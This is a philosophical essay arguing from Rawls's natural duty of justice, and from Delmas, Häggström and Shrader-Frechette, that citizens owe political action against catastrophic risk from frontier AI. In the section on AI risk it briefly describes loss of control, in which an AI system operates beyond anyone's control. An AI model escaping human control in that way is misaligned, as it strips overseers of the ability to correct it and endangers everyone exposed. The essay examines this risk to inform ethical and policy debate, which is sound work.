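# The natural duty of justice and political action against AI risk

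## Rawls's natural duty of justice and the argument about AI risk

The natural duty of justice is a moral duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls counted it among the duties that people have simply as persons, whether or not they have agreed to them. Philosophers mainly used it to explain why citizens should obey the laws of a reasonably just state. Some later writers argue that the same duty can require people to resist seriously unjust institutions.

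A few companies are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems that many researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, think could kill people on an enormous scale. Nearly everyone would share the danger, but very few people have had any say in it. If it is unjust to expose people to such a danger in this way, the natural duty of justice may require ordinary citizens to act against it by pressing for regulation, withholding their labour or money, or protesting. The same reasoning may not apply to an asteroid, which could kill as many people without anyone having wronged them. Whether the duty requires political action against AI risk depends largely on what exactly the duty contains and why anyone should accept it.

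### Natural duties and obligations

Rawls divides the moral requirements on individuals into obligations and natural duties. People acquire obligations through voluntary acts, such as making a promise, marrying, running for public office or even joining a game. The rules of the practice determine what a person must do, and she owes it to particular people, those who take part with her. Rawls traces all obligations to the principle of fairness, which requires a person to do her part in an institution if the institution is just and she has willingly accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

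Natural duties apply without any such act, so never having promised to be kind does not excuse cruelty. They hold between all people as moral equals, and their content does not generally depend on the rules of any institution. Rawls's examples include the duties not to injure others and not to cause unnecessary suffering, and the duty of mutual aid, which is to help someone in need or danger when the helper can do so without excessive risk or loss.

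The difference matters in politics because hardly anyone chooses the state they are born into. It is hard to identify an act by which the average citizen accepts a constitution, and Rawls concludes that citizens generally have no political obligation in his strict sense. According to *Natural duty of justice* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, he had earlier held that merely receiving benefits from just social arrangements creates a moral obligation to obey the law. In *A Theory of Justice*, the principle of fairness covers only those who take office or who, being better placed, have advanced their aims through the system, so the natural duty of justice has to cover everyone else.

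The same division separates people inside the AI industry from people outside it. An engineer at an AI company has a contract, and perhaps professional obligations that come with it. A nurse or a farmer has done nothing that would give her an obligation about how companies build AI, so if she has a duty to act, it must be one she did not acquire. That duty must probably also cross borders, since a system built in California could harm people in Chile. Natural duties meet both conditions, but because they are so general, Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, has to defend them against the objection that they cannot explain a citizen's particular tie to her own country.

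### What the duty requires

Rawls states the duty in two parts. The first requires us "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to ...". These institutions need only be as just as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances. The second requires us to "further just arrangements not yet established", at least when we can do so "without too much cost to ourselves".

When Rawls restates the duty some two hundred pages later, the limit has changed from "too much cost" to "little cost". He does not comment on the change and may not have noticed it, but the two phrases could demand quite different things of people. Giving up a month's pay for a great public good might not be too much cost, but few people would call it little. If the limit is "little cost", the duty to build new institutions might demand no more than an informed vote and an occasional letter to a legislator.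 "Too much cost" leaves room to argue about resigning from a well-paid job. Neither version requires great self-sacrifice, which Rawls classes as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not a duty. He also applies the cost limit only to building new institutions, and states no similar limit on complying with just ones that already exist.

For Rawls, an institution is just if it satisfies his two principles of justice. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the worst off. Since neither principle mentions risk, anyone who wants to apply the natural duty of justice to a dangerous technology has to show separately that imposing the danger is unjust, perhaps by appealing to the basic liberty that protects the integrity of the person.

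### Why people would choose it

Rawls defends the duty, like the rest of his theory, with the original position, an imaginary meeting at which people choose the principles that will govern their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves.

The people in this position, whom Rawls calls the parties, choose the principles for institutions before those for individuals, and his argument depends partly on that order. Suppose they had adopted the two principles of justice for institutions but told individuals to follow the principle of utility, which directs each person to maximise the total or average satisfaction of everyone. A citizen deciding how to vote could then face conflicting instructions. As a member of a just society she should support the law that best fits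 the two principles, but as an individual she should support the law that produces the most satisfaction, which may be a different law. Rawls thinks the simplest solution is to extend the principles of justice to individuals, as a duty to support and further the arrangements that satisfy those principles.

Rawls argues that the parties would gain nothing by making the duty conditional on consent, although a contract theory might seem to favour this. The first principle already guarantees their equal liberties, so a consent requirement would add no protection. It would also make just institutions less stable. Such institutions provide public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute, so each person is tempted to let others contribute. Even fair-minded people hold back when they suspect that others are doing so. Rawls compares this with disarmament agreements, where mutual fear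 can keep even just people in permanent hostility. If political duties depended on consent, citizens would have to wonder who had consented and what counts as consent, and the state might have to rely more on force. Citizens avoid this doubt when they all know that the duty binds everyone.

This is a good argument for supporting existing institutions but a weaker one for building new ones, because an institution has to exist before anyone can stabilise it. The duty to build rests mainly on the earlier point about consistency between the principles for institutions and those for individuals. Rawls's reasoning for mutual aid can strengthen the case. He argues that the person in need gains far more than the helper loses, and that everyone benefits from knowing that help would come. Somebody behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to live where the institutions that ought to protect her are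 missing, so she would want other people to help create them, at least if each had to give up little. Rawls does not spell this out, though he says that similar reasons support many of the natural duties. The duty to build matters for AI because people would have to build or rebuild most of the relevant institutions.

### The argument about AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, cause harm on the scale of the worst wars and epidemics. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, whereas *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay opposing a race to build artificial general intelligence, reserves the word "catastrophic" for at least 100 million deaths or something comparably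 bad. Loss of control is the least familiar route to catastrophe. According to a summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, an AI system would operate beyond anyone's control, and regaining control might be very expensive or worse. On average, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. That figure is a summary of opinions, and the financial threshold makes it hard to interpret, since a single severe hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars. The possibility of mass death matters most for an argument about justice.

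The argument also relies on the idea of an authorised risk, meaning one approved by a procedure that the people exposed to it have reason to accept. This condition is weaker than requiring each of them to consent. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions and to help establish missing ones at reasonable cost.
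2. Where there is serious injustice, this duty requires people to take political action against it, if useful action is available at reasonable cost.
3. Imposing a grave risk on other people without authorisation is a serious injustice.
4. The development of frontier AI imposes a grave risk on other people without authorisation.
5. Citizens can take useful political action against this at reasonable cost.

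Therefore, citizens have a duty to take political action against the risk from frontier AI. A further premise marks the limit of the argument:

6. Natural hazards, such as asteroids and diseases that spread from animals, involve no injustice, so they create no such duty.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 5. Premise 1 and a modest part of premise 2 come from Rawls. In his example of the voter, a citizen who accepts the principles of justice should vote for the party or law that best fits them and urge others to do the same. This example doesn't settle whether the duty extends to strikes, boycotts or lawbreaking. For that, the argument has to draw on philosophers such as Candice Delmas, whose book *A Duty to Resist* is guided by activists who recognised a responsibility to resist injustice.

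The complaint about missing approval in premise 3 can rest on a duty that binds people without their consent, because it does not require each person to agree. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, explains that such a requirement would be too strong, because nobody could carry out any large engineering project if every affected person had a veto. He objects instead to the lack of collective consent with democratic legitimacy. Rawls's parties could accept both the duty of justice and a requirement that those who endanger everyone first obtain approval through a fair procedure.

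Experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. On Rawls's view, the natural duty of justice does not depend on having caused the problem. Developers may have much heavier duties than anyone else, and citizens may still have a duty to help build the institutions that would hold developers to theirs. This is a reply to the objection that the duty to act belongs to companies and officials, and that it is perverse to place it on the people in danger. How much each citizen must do is harder to say, particularly if most other people do nothing.

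Premises 1 to 5 establish at most a duty other things being equal, which Rawls, following the British philosopher W. D. Ross, distinguishes from a duty all things considered. A person with a sick child to look after, or one already working against some other grave injustice, may have stronger reasons to spend her time elsewhere. Rawls admits that he has no general rule for ranking duties when they conflict.

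The conclusion about AI does not require premise 6, but the premise shows that the argument depends on injustice, not just the size of the danger. If size were enough, a large asteroid would also create a duty of justice. On this argument, a smaller danger that people impose on one another could create the duty where a larger natural one does not. Public discussion usually groups threats by their size. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but a respondent could agree without believing that anyone had done wrong.

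The closest support for premise 6 in *A Theory of Justice* is a passage about natural talents. Rawls writes that their distribution "is neither just nor unjust", because it is a fact of nature. This reasoning extends easily to asteroids, though he does not apply it to them. He adds that institutions can deal with such facts justly or unjustly, which complicates the premise, since a government might respond unjustly to a plague that nobody caused. Even where no injustice exists, people may have a duty of beneficence, which is the duty to help those in need when the burden on them is reasonable. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, explains how justice and beneficence differ in practice. A person with a right to help can demand it, and others may enforce the demand, while a person who depends on beneficence can only ask for help.

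### Neighbouring arguments

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine all of these premises, which come from literatures that are seldom discussed together. Philosophers who discuss the natural duty of justice have mostly asked why people should obey the law. Those who study the ethics of risk tend to begin with everyday activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025), for example, begins with cars whose brakes fail and appliances that short-circuit. Writers on AI usually address governments and companies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, but leaves open what a citizen must do when her state fails to act.

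Other recent work comes closer in some respects. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) considers resistance to the power of algorithms in constitutional terms, but it examines whether people have meaningful ways to resist, and a right to resist does not by itself establish a duty to do so. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed and from a claim to have its risks controlled. They think both of these are probably valid but do not set out to defend them. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, does describe a shared responsibility to examine the development and use of AI by the standard of justice, but this is a responsibility to deliberate,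 which someone could discharge without ever joining a campaign.

Häggström comes closest to making the whole argument. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The driver asks permission, but AI companies, Häggström observes, have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking, and to go on without clear democratic consent "seems like an injustice against all of us". He ends by calling for strict regulation and for mobilising the many people who, according to polls, want AI development to slow down. This is a version of premises 3 and 4, with a suggestion of premise 5. He does not appeal to Rawls or try to show that any particular citizen has a duty to take political action. The natural duty of justice could supply that duty, provided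 that a duty to support just institutions can become a duty to resist unjust ones.

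## How a duty to support just institutions becomes a duty to resist injustice

Rawls wrote about unjust laws mainly to explain why citizens should usually obey them. His argument applies to a "nearly just" society. Simmons (2010) explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* that Rawls meant a constitutional democracy whose basic institutions mostly follow the right principles of justice but which still contains some serious injustices. Laws in a democracy come from majority votes, and majorities sometimes get things wrong through ignorance or self-interest. No workable constitution would prevent this, so anyone who supports a just constitution has to put up with some unjust laws, as long as those laws stay within certain limits. Rawls adds a duty of civility, which requires people not to use every fault in their institutions as an excuse for disobedience.

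Rawls sets important limits on the duty to obey unjust laws. The burden of these laws must not keep falling on the same people, so he doubts that a minority which has suffered injustice for many years has to obey. No one has to accept the loss of basic liberties, whether their own or other people's. When Rawls introduces the problem of civil disobedience, he describes a conflict between the duty to comply with a majority's laws and both the right to defend one's liberties and "the duty to oppose injustice". He therefore already recognised something like a duty to resist. He says little about thoroughly corrupt societies because he thinks it obvious that people may at least oppose them without violence.

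Most of this concerns laws that order people to do something unjust or to submit to it. The complaint about AI risk is instead that the law allows companies to create a danger. A citizen can press for stricter laws, or turn down a job at an AI company, without disobeying any law. The duty to obey becomes an obstacle, perhaps a considerable one, only when campaigners consider breaking the law. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, suggests that a legal system is just enough to create an obligation to obey if keeping it is more likely to promote justice than replacing it with another system or with none. A democracy that fails to control one dangerous technology could easily pass this test. On Walton's view, the obligation can extend even to unjust laws within such a system, although other reasons may outweigh it.

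### From obedience to resistance

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Delmas argues that the reasons philosophers have given for obeying the law also require resistance when injustice is serious. She uses four of these reasons: the natural duty of justice, the principle of fairness, the Samaritan duty to rescue people from danger, and membership in a political community. She thinks anyone who accepts one of these as a source of obligation is already committed to a duty to resist. Earlier defenders of civil disobedience usually argued only that it is sometimes permissible.

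Delmas's opening example is the Freedom Rides of 1961, when Black and white activists rode buses together through the American South to challenge segregation, and mobs beat them severely. When a journalist asked one of the white riders why he felt responsible, he answered that it was every American's responsibility. Delmas agrees, but she does not think everyone had to board a bus. The duty lets people choose when and how to act and does not demand heroic sacrifice, but it rules out doing nothing, because she regards inaction as support for the status quo. She counts petitions, boycotts and lawbreaking as resistance, including the covert or offensive lawbreaking that she calls uncivil disobedience. In NUPR's interview *All About Incivility*, she says that what each person must do depends on their talents, opportunities and social position. She also wants the argument to work for readers who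 think the United States is nearly just, although she doubts that it is.

The natural duty of justice leads most directly to a duty to resist injustice through its requirement to help establish just institutions that do not yet exist. Where an unjust institution operates, the just one that ought to replace it is missing, and people can establish it only by opposing the unjust one in order to change or remove it. So people who have a duty to help build the just institution also have a duty to take some permissible and useful step against the unjust one, if doing so would not burden them too much. Usually they have several such steps to choose from, which is a good reason to leave the choice to them, as Delmas does.

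This reasoning supports reform better than it supports obstruction. In the interview, Delmas describes the duty of justice as requiring people to frustrate ongoing wrongs as well as to support just institutions. Rawls's two-part statement does not mention frustrating wrongs. A farmer who hid a fugitive slave prevented a terrible wrong, but he may have done nothing to establish a just institution. Justice very plausibly required him to hide the slave, but that requirement adds something to Rawls's duty. A duty to campaign for an AI licensing authority follows quite directly from Rawls's wording. A duty to refuse to work for an AI company follows only if refusing helps to create such an institution, or if the duty of justice includes frustrating wrongs.

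Some of the injustices that Delmas discusses under this heading resemble the complaint about AI. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they include keeping important issues out of public deliberation and policies that keep the public ignorant. In a short commentary on page 99 of the book, Delmas (2018) argues that the duty of justice can require people to blow the whistle on such ignorance, even by disclosing state secrets. She cites Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance and the Panama Papers, which exposed tax evasion by the wealthy. An employee who knew that an AI company was concealing a grave danger would be in a similar position, although Delmas mostly discusses governments.

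### Fairness, rescue and membership

Delmas also bases a duty to resist injustice on the principle of fairness. The principle tells people to do their part in just schemes that benefit them, and she extends it to unjust schemes. Bertram (2018), in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, illustrates her argument with an extortion racket. Someone who profits from such an obviously unfair scheme should stop profiting and work to put things right for the victims. When a whole society's arrangements are unfair, leaving them is often too great a burden, and working out who should repay whom may be too complicated, so Delmas concludes that the people who benefit should press for radical reform instead.

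This ground could apply to people who profit from AI while others share the danger. Investors and highly paid engineers are the clearest cases, and ordinary customers are a weaker one. It cannot apply to somebody who gains nothing from AI. The comparison with a racket is also imperfect, because the people who gain are in danger too. A garment worker suffers so that a shopper can save money, but a shareholder in an AI company would die in the same catastrophe as everybody else. The unfairness would have to lie in how the rewards are divided, or in the shareholder having chosen the risk when the others did not.

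The Samaritan duty requires people to rescue others from serious danger when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman used it to explain political obligation, arguing that the state rescues everyone from the dangers of life without government and that each citizen must contribute to the rescue. Delmas points out that states also leave people in danger and sometimes forbid others to help them, as when a government bans assistance to undocumented migrants in the desert. In such cases, the duty to rescue may require people to disobey the law.

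If frontier AI threatens people's lives, the Samaritan duty might require others to help protect them. But the duty does not depend on what caused the danger. It would apply to a village below a failing dam whether negligence or an earthquake had damaged the dam, and it would cover asteroids and natural pandemics as well as AI. It is close to Rawls's duty of mutual aid, and so to the duty of beneficence. Someone who relies on it therefore cannot explain why AI risk should create a different kind of duty from a natural hazard. The duty may even apply more strongly to some natural hazards, because it applies most clearly when people are in evident danger. An asteroid on a well-measured collision course is a more evident danger than a loss of control over AI, about which experts disagree widely.

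The last ground is membership. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Delmas argues that members of a political community have obligations to one another that include resisting violations of dignity. Bertram finds this the hardest of the four grounds to grasp as a general claim. He distinguishes cases where a state denies people full membership, for example by taking the vote from convicted criminals, from cases where it denies them respect as human beings. AI risk does not obviously deprive anyone of citizenship. A company that risks people's lives without asking them may well fail to respect them, but this applies equally to Chileans and Californians, so common humanity explains the wrong better than shared citizenship does.

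### Whether the new duty follows from the old ones

Of Delmas's four grounds, only the duty of justice both binds people who gain nothing from AI and distinguishes AI risk from natural hazards. The argument about AI therefore depends heavily on whether that duty implies a duty to resist. Michael Sevel (2022), in a review published by Rutgers University, complains that Delmas never makes the connection clear. In some places she writes that duties to resist rest on the same grounds as the duty to obey, and in others that they are a "friendly extension" of it. Sevel thinks it would be dramatic if those grounds entailed duties to resist, particularly since Delmas thinks resistance may include violence. If they are merely compatible with such duties, a liberal could consistently accept a duty to resist but would not have to.

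Rawls's duty to help establish just institutions entails a duty to oppose unjust ones, and is not merely compatible with it, provided that the opposition is useful, permissible and not too burdensome. Permissibility is the difficult condition for Delmas, because she wants to include lawbreaking and occasionally violence, and Rawls's principle cannot by itself show that these are permissible. Writing to a legislator hardly raises this difficulty.

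The principle of fairness is a weaker basis for a duty to resist injustice. It requires people who benefit from a just scheme to contribute to it, which implies nothing about people who benefit from an unjust one. Delmas therefore needs a separate principle against profiting from other people's mistreatment. That principle is plausible, but someone could reject it and still accept the principle of fairness.

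Lafont (2023), in *Getting the duty to resist right*, objects that Delmas tries to derive a duty to disobey gravely unjust laws from duties less stringent than those that could plausibly support it. Lafont argues that the violation of fundamental rights is enough to ground the duty, so appeals to weaker principles are unnecessary, and they mislead people about what they owe to victims and why. This objection is often convincing. When a family hid a Jewish child from the Nazis, surely the best explanation of why they should have done so is that the Nazis would have murdered the child. It would be bizarre to say that the family had benefited from an unfair scheme and needed to make amends.

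Lafont's examples of the weaker principles are fairness, the Samaritan duty and associative obligations. Her objection seems less damaging to the duty of justice. A person's right to life forbids others to kill him, but it does not directly determine how much time a stranger in another city must spend on preventing the killing. A general duty to help secure just institutions fills this gap. Lafont could answer that fundamental rights themselves require everyone to help protect them, but such a duty would be hard to tell apart from the natural duty of justice.

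Her point about stringency is harder to answer. A duty that applies only when it requires little sacrifice seems too weak a response to a violation of the right to life. If AI companies are violating that right, citizens may owe more than Rawls's duty requires. But some philosophers doubt that exposing a person to a risk violates her rights when no harm follows. If they are right, a theory based only on rights violations might give citizens no duty to act on AI until it was too late to prevent the harm.

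Another limit concerns societies that do not recognise an injustice at all. In *Clarifying Our Duties to Resist*, Lim examines the idea that a society's shared principles support a duty to obey in just conditions and a duty to resist in unjust ones. Lim accepts this where a society fails to live up to its own principles, but argues that it does not hold where those principles are themselves part of the injustice. The main example is the American suffragist Susan B. Anthony, who was arrested for voting illegally in the 1872 presidential election. Anthony appealed to the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to abridge the privileges of citizens. In another case, *Minor v. Happersett* (1875), the Supreme Court held unanimously that women had always been citizens but that citizenship did not bring a right to vote. Public opinion largely supported this view, since many people thought women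 naturally suited to the home. By the shared conception of equality, there was no injustice to resist. The suffragists had to propose a wider conception and persuade others to accept it.

How far Lim's argument affects AI depends on which shared principle we apply. Many countries forbid companies to sell a new drug or open a nuclear power station until a public authority has approved it. If the principle behind these laws is that nobody may put the public in grave danger without approval, allowing AI companies to do so departs from a principle that people already accept. But people also widely accept that a company may develop a new product unless the law forbids it. A campaigner who rejects that view for dangerous technologies is closer to Anthony's position, and has to change people's minds about justice before they will see her campaign as resistance to injustice. Lim concludes only that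 the campaigner's duty must rest on the better principle the campaigner proposes, not that she has no duty. Rawls's duty allows for this, because it requires people to further institutions that satisfy the correct principles of justice, whether or not their neighbours accept those principles.

The campaigners may themselves be wrong. Ten-Herng Lai (2019), reviewing Delmas's book in the journal *Ethics*, mentions anti-abortion activists who murdered abortion providers because they were certain they were right. Delmas recommends vigilance against propaganda and self-deception, and open-mindedness in discussion with others. Lai replies that unlucky circumstances may prevent people from developing these virtues. Jessup Little raises the related problem of injustices that nobody recognises at the time, and finds no explanation in the book of how people could fulfil their duty to resist them.

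Delmas relies on the economist Amartya Sen's remark that it is easier to identify injustice than to say what justice is. Sevel considers this poor moral epistemology. Sen's approach works fairly well for a mob that attacks a bus, but badly for AI risk, where the harm has not happened and may never happen. Delmas's definitions do not quite fit AI risk either. She defines agent injustice as the direct and deliberate imposition of harm by some individuals on others, and structural injustice as the unintended result of social processes based on unacceptable values or beliefs. AI developers may knowingly create a risk without intending any harm. To apply the duty to resist to their conduct, one has to show that creating the risk is itself unjust.

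### Other routes to resistance

Tommie Shelby, in *Dark Ghettos* (2016), considers what justice requires of people who suffer injustice, particularly poor Black Americans in segregated neighbourhoods. He separates civic obligations, which depend on reciprocity between citizens, from natural duties, which do not. A society that treats some of its members very unjustly cannot expect them to keep doing their part as though it were fair, so some of their civic obligations lapse. Their natural duties remain, including the duty of justice, so even the oppressed have some responsibility to help bring about a just society. If Shelby is right, being a victim does not exempt someone from this duty. That matters for AI because the people in danger are largely the same people who would have to act.

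The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is more doubtful about this. It suggests that, for the oppressed, resistance looks more like a right than a duty, because they would suffer most if the struggle failed and should have a large say in when it begins. The duty to resist would then fall mainly on privileged people. This worry is reasonable in a dictatorship or a segregated town. It has less force for a comfortable voter who is among the billions exposed to AI risk, because she is unlikely to face violence for signing a petition.

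In *When All Else Fails* (2018), Jason Brennan starts instead from the ordinary ethics of defending oneself and others. Most people think that a bystander may use force to stop one civilian from murdering another if nothing gentler would work. Brennan argues that the same rules apply when the attacker is a police officer or other agent of the state, even in a democracy. His argument mostly establishes permissions, so it cannot show by itself that anyone must act. It is also designed for particular wrongs that someone can stop on the spot, whereas AI risk comes from long projects involving thousands of people who are not attacking anyone. And as long as citizens can still vote, organise and sue, they cannot claim that nothing gentler than force would work.

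Simon Caney's *Responding to Global Injustice* (2015) discusses injustice on a scale closer to that of AI risk. One of his examples is a Kenyan farmer who remains poor because rich countries subsidise their own farmers and put tariffs on foreign crops. Caney argues that people in such positions have a right to resist, either by securing what justice entitles them to or by trying to change the institutions that deprive them of it. Like the farmer, most people whom an American or Chinese AI company might endanger have no vote in the country where the harm originates. Caney's argument could therefore justify resistance by outsiders, whom Rawls's account of civil disobedience leaves out. But a right to resist does not oblige anyone to use it, so the claim that people ought to resist would still need something like the natural duty of justice.

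### Pollution and the duties of citizens

The closest precedent for a citizen's duty to act against technological danger is Kristin Shrader-Frechette's work on pollution. Her book *Taking Action, Saving Lives* (2007) urges ordinary people to oppose pollution, and her *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice* (2007) sets out the central argument. She cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that industrial pollution causes about 60,000 cancer deaths in the United States each year, and evidence that children, minorities, poor people and manual workers suffer most. She argues that ordinary citizens share responsibility for this harm, though polluters bear the most, followed by officials who fail to stop them.

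Shrader-Frechette begins by claiming that an institutional order is presumably unjust if it protects some people's human rights far better than others'. Citizens are partly responsible for such an order if they elect its leaders and take part in its economy. They must then defend it, withdraw from it or compensate for what they have unfairly gained. Since withdrawal is seldom realistic, those who cannot defend the order should compensate, and the best way to do so is to work to end the injustice. Powers, reviewing the book, notes that Shrader-Frechette adapts this argument from Thomas Pogge's work on global poverty. Like Pogge, she appeals to the more urgent duty not to harm people rather than to beneficence.

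Shrader-Frechette argues that citizens are responsible for injustice partly because they benefit from it. She estimates that the average American household saved about $650 a year because sweatshops made so much of its clothing, more than four times what it gave in foreign aid through taxes and donations. The rest of their responsibility comes from electing the governments that permit the harm. This second argument is weaker. She observes that people hold citizens of democracies more responsible for their governments' injustices than they hold citizens of totalitarian states, and infers that citizens of democracies must have some responsibility. But people might be wrong about this, and one voter has very little influence. She does accept that a citizen's responsibility depends partly on their ability to change things.

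Citizens can excuse themselves by showing that the harm arose naturally, that its victims have received adequate compensation, or that no workable alternative exists. The first excuse does not apply to AI, because people build it deliberately. Defenders of AI might say that new medicines and greater wealth will compensate the public for the risk. Shrader-Frechette's reply about pollution seems to apply to this second excuse, since people without a real choice have not agreed to the exchange, and children could not have agreed to it. It is also hard to see how anyone could compensate the dead. The third excuse looks stronger, since a company may argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would carry on. Shrader-Frechette would ask the company for detailed evidence that no alternative exists.

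She also ranks citizens' responsibility by what their leaders do. It is greatest when leaders legally require harm to others. It becomes progressively smaller when they allow the harm, fail to prevent it, or fail to enforce laws against it, and is smaller again when they fail to relieve natural harms such as hurricanes. A government that leaves frontier AI largely unregulated is allowing a danger or failing to prevent it, so on this scale its citizens have considerably more responsibility for AI risk than for hurricanes. Their having any responsibility for hurricanes is consistent with the premise that natural hazards involve no injustice, but only if they are responsible for their leaders' failure to help.

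Shrader-Frechette's argument needs some changes before it can apply to AI. She defines environmental injustice partly by its unequal burdens, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would burden people equally. The injustice would have to lie in the severity of the danger and in the violation of what she regards as human rights to know about serious risks and to consent to them. Basing the duty on compensation for benefits also limits whom it covers. Somebody who has gained $50 from AI might owe only $50 worth of effort, and a person who has gained nothing, and has no vote in the countries that allow the risk, might owe nothing. The natural duty of justice would still apply to such a person. The compensation argument is more useful for explaining why investors, users and voters in those countries may owe more than such a person does.

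It also gives scientists special duties. Lacey (2008), in a review for *Ethics*, says they have these duties because industry uses scientific knowledge to create the danger, and because scientists are better able than anyone else to understand it. Some have also lent their authority to companies that deny or minimise the harm. Shrader-Frechette documents several abuses, including inferring from "there is no scientific evidence that there are risks" that "there is scientific evidence that there are no risks", when nobody has done enough research to know. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake about catastrophes that have never occurred. She argues that people often have to act before the uncertainty is resolved, and favours delaying new technologies until researchers have studied their long-term dangers.

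For everyone else, the first step is to get information about the danger. Shrader-Frechette (2008), in *How to Take Action*, calls this step "both the easiest and the hardest". Information about AI is probably even harder to get. A resident worried about her tap water can send a sample to a laboratory, but she cannot inspect an AI system that a company has not released.

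## When imposing a technological risk is an injustice

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die. The pedestrian has not agreed to this risk, but few people think the driver wrongs him. A drunk driver who speeds down the same street does wrong him, even if she hits nobody.

People may have a right not to be put at risk by others, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that attempts to say precisely what this right involves run into "notorious puzzles". Sven Ove Hansson (2004) sets out the main one in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. A right against every chance of harm, however small, would forbid driving and almost everything else, but a right against only the larger chances needs a cut-off, and theories of rights have no obvious way to supply one. Hansson takes this point from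 Robert Nozick, who noted that such theories condemn the theft of even a penny. If they set no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see why they should set a minimum probability. The size of a risk also leaves out much of what matters, such as whether someone who risks a life to get rich is risking his own or a stranger's.

Some philosophers try to explain the wrong of imposing a risk by treating the risk itself as a harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, report that John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path, which leaves her fewer safe options even if she never steps on one. Oberdiek takes the size of a risk to depend on the evidence available to a reasonable person, and *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* replies that risk in this sense does not harm anyone. Maheshwari (2021) argues that risk is plausibly a harm only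 where it has bad consequences of its own, such as distress. This seems right. If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend, and the gun does not fire and the friend never finds out, it is hard to say how the friend's life has gone worse. The wrong must lie mainly in how the person treated the friend.

### Individual consent

On the strictest test, a risk is unjust unless everyone exposed to it consents. This works well for surgery, boxing and mountaineering, where the people in danger are few and easy to identify, and any of them can decline without stopping the others from going ahead. It also explains why a taxi driver must ask his passengers before he tries something dangerous.

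The test fails when one activity endangers many people at once. Hansson points out that each resident of a town could veto anyone else's driving, or a neighbour's coal fire because of the smoke. The result would be a "society of stalemates". Stopping an activity is often risky too. If closing a coal power station would cause winter blackouts, a resident on a ventilator could veto the closure while her asthmatic neighbour vetoed keeping the station open, so both options would be unjust under the test.

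One could try to save the idea by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions, as Rawls does with the original position. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, Hansson explains why this settles little. Rawls's parties don't know how likely they are to end up in any given social position, so they choose the society whose worst position is as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a similar meeting in which everyone has an equal chance of being any member of society. His participants choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average benefit weighted by the probability of each outcome. They might accept a technology that would probably make everyone richer but had a tiny chance of killing everyone, while Rawls's parties would probably refuse it. The decision rule determines the result, so the agreement adds nothing. But people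 who disagree about how much danger to accept could still agree on a fair procedure for deciding, and authorisation requires only that much agreement.

### A fair exchange of risks and benefits

Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but that other considerations can override this right. To find out when they do, he tries a series of rules and revises each in light of an example.

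The rule closest to ordinary risk analysis allows any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or they can release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and 10 if they release the gas, so the rule requires them to send him. Hansson thinks the managers could reasonably refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. But a rule that every risk must benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive to the shops.

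Hansson's solution is to allow a risk only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, put up with the risks of one another's driving, and all of them gain. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One town may live with the fumes from a factory whose products another town uses, while the second town lives with the fumes from a factory that supplies the first. The system must be equitable because one that benefits everyone a little could still be unfair, for example if a lower class did all the dangerous jobs and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

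This test permits careful driving but rules out drunk driving, because the drunk driver takes a liberty that she could not sensibly grant to everyone else. It also requires anyone who creates a technological risk to justify exposing each person to that risk, rather than just show that the technology will do more good than harm overall.

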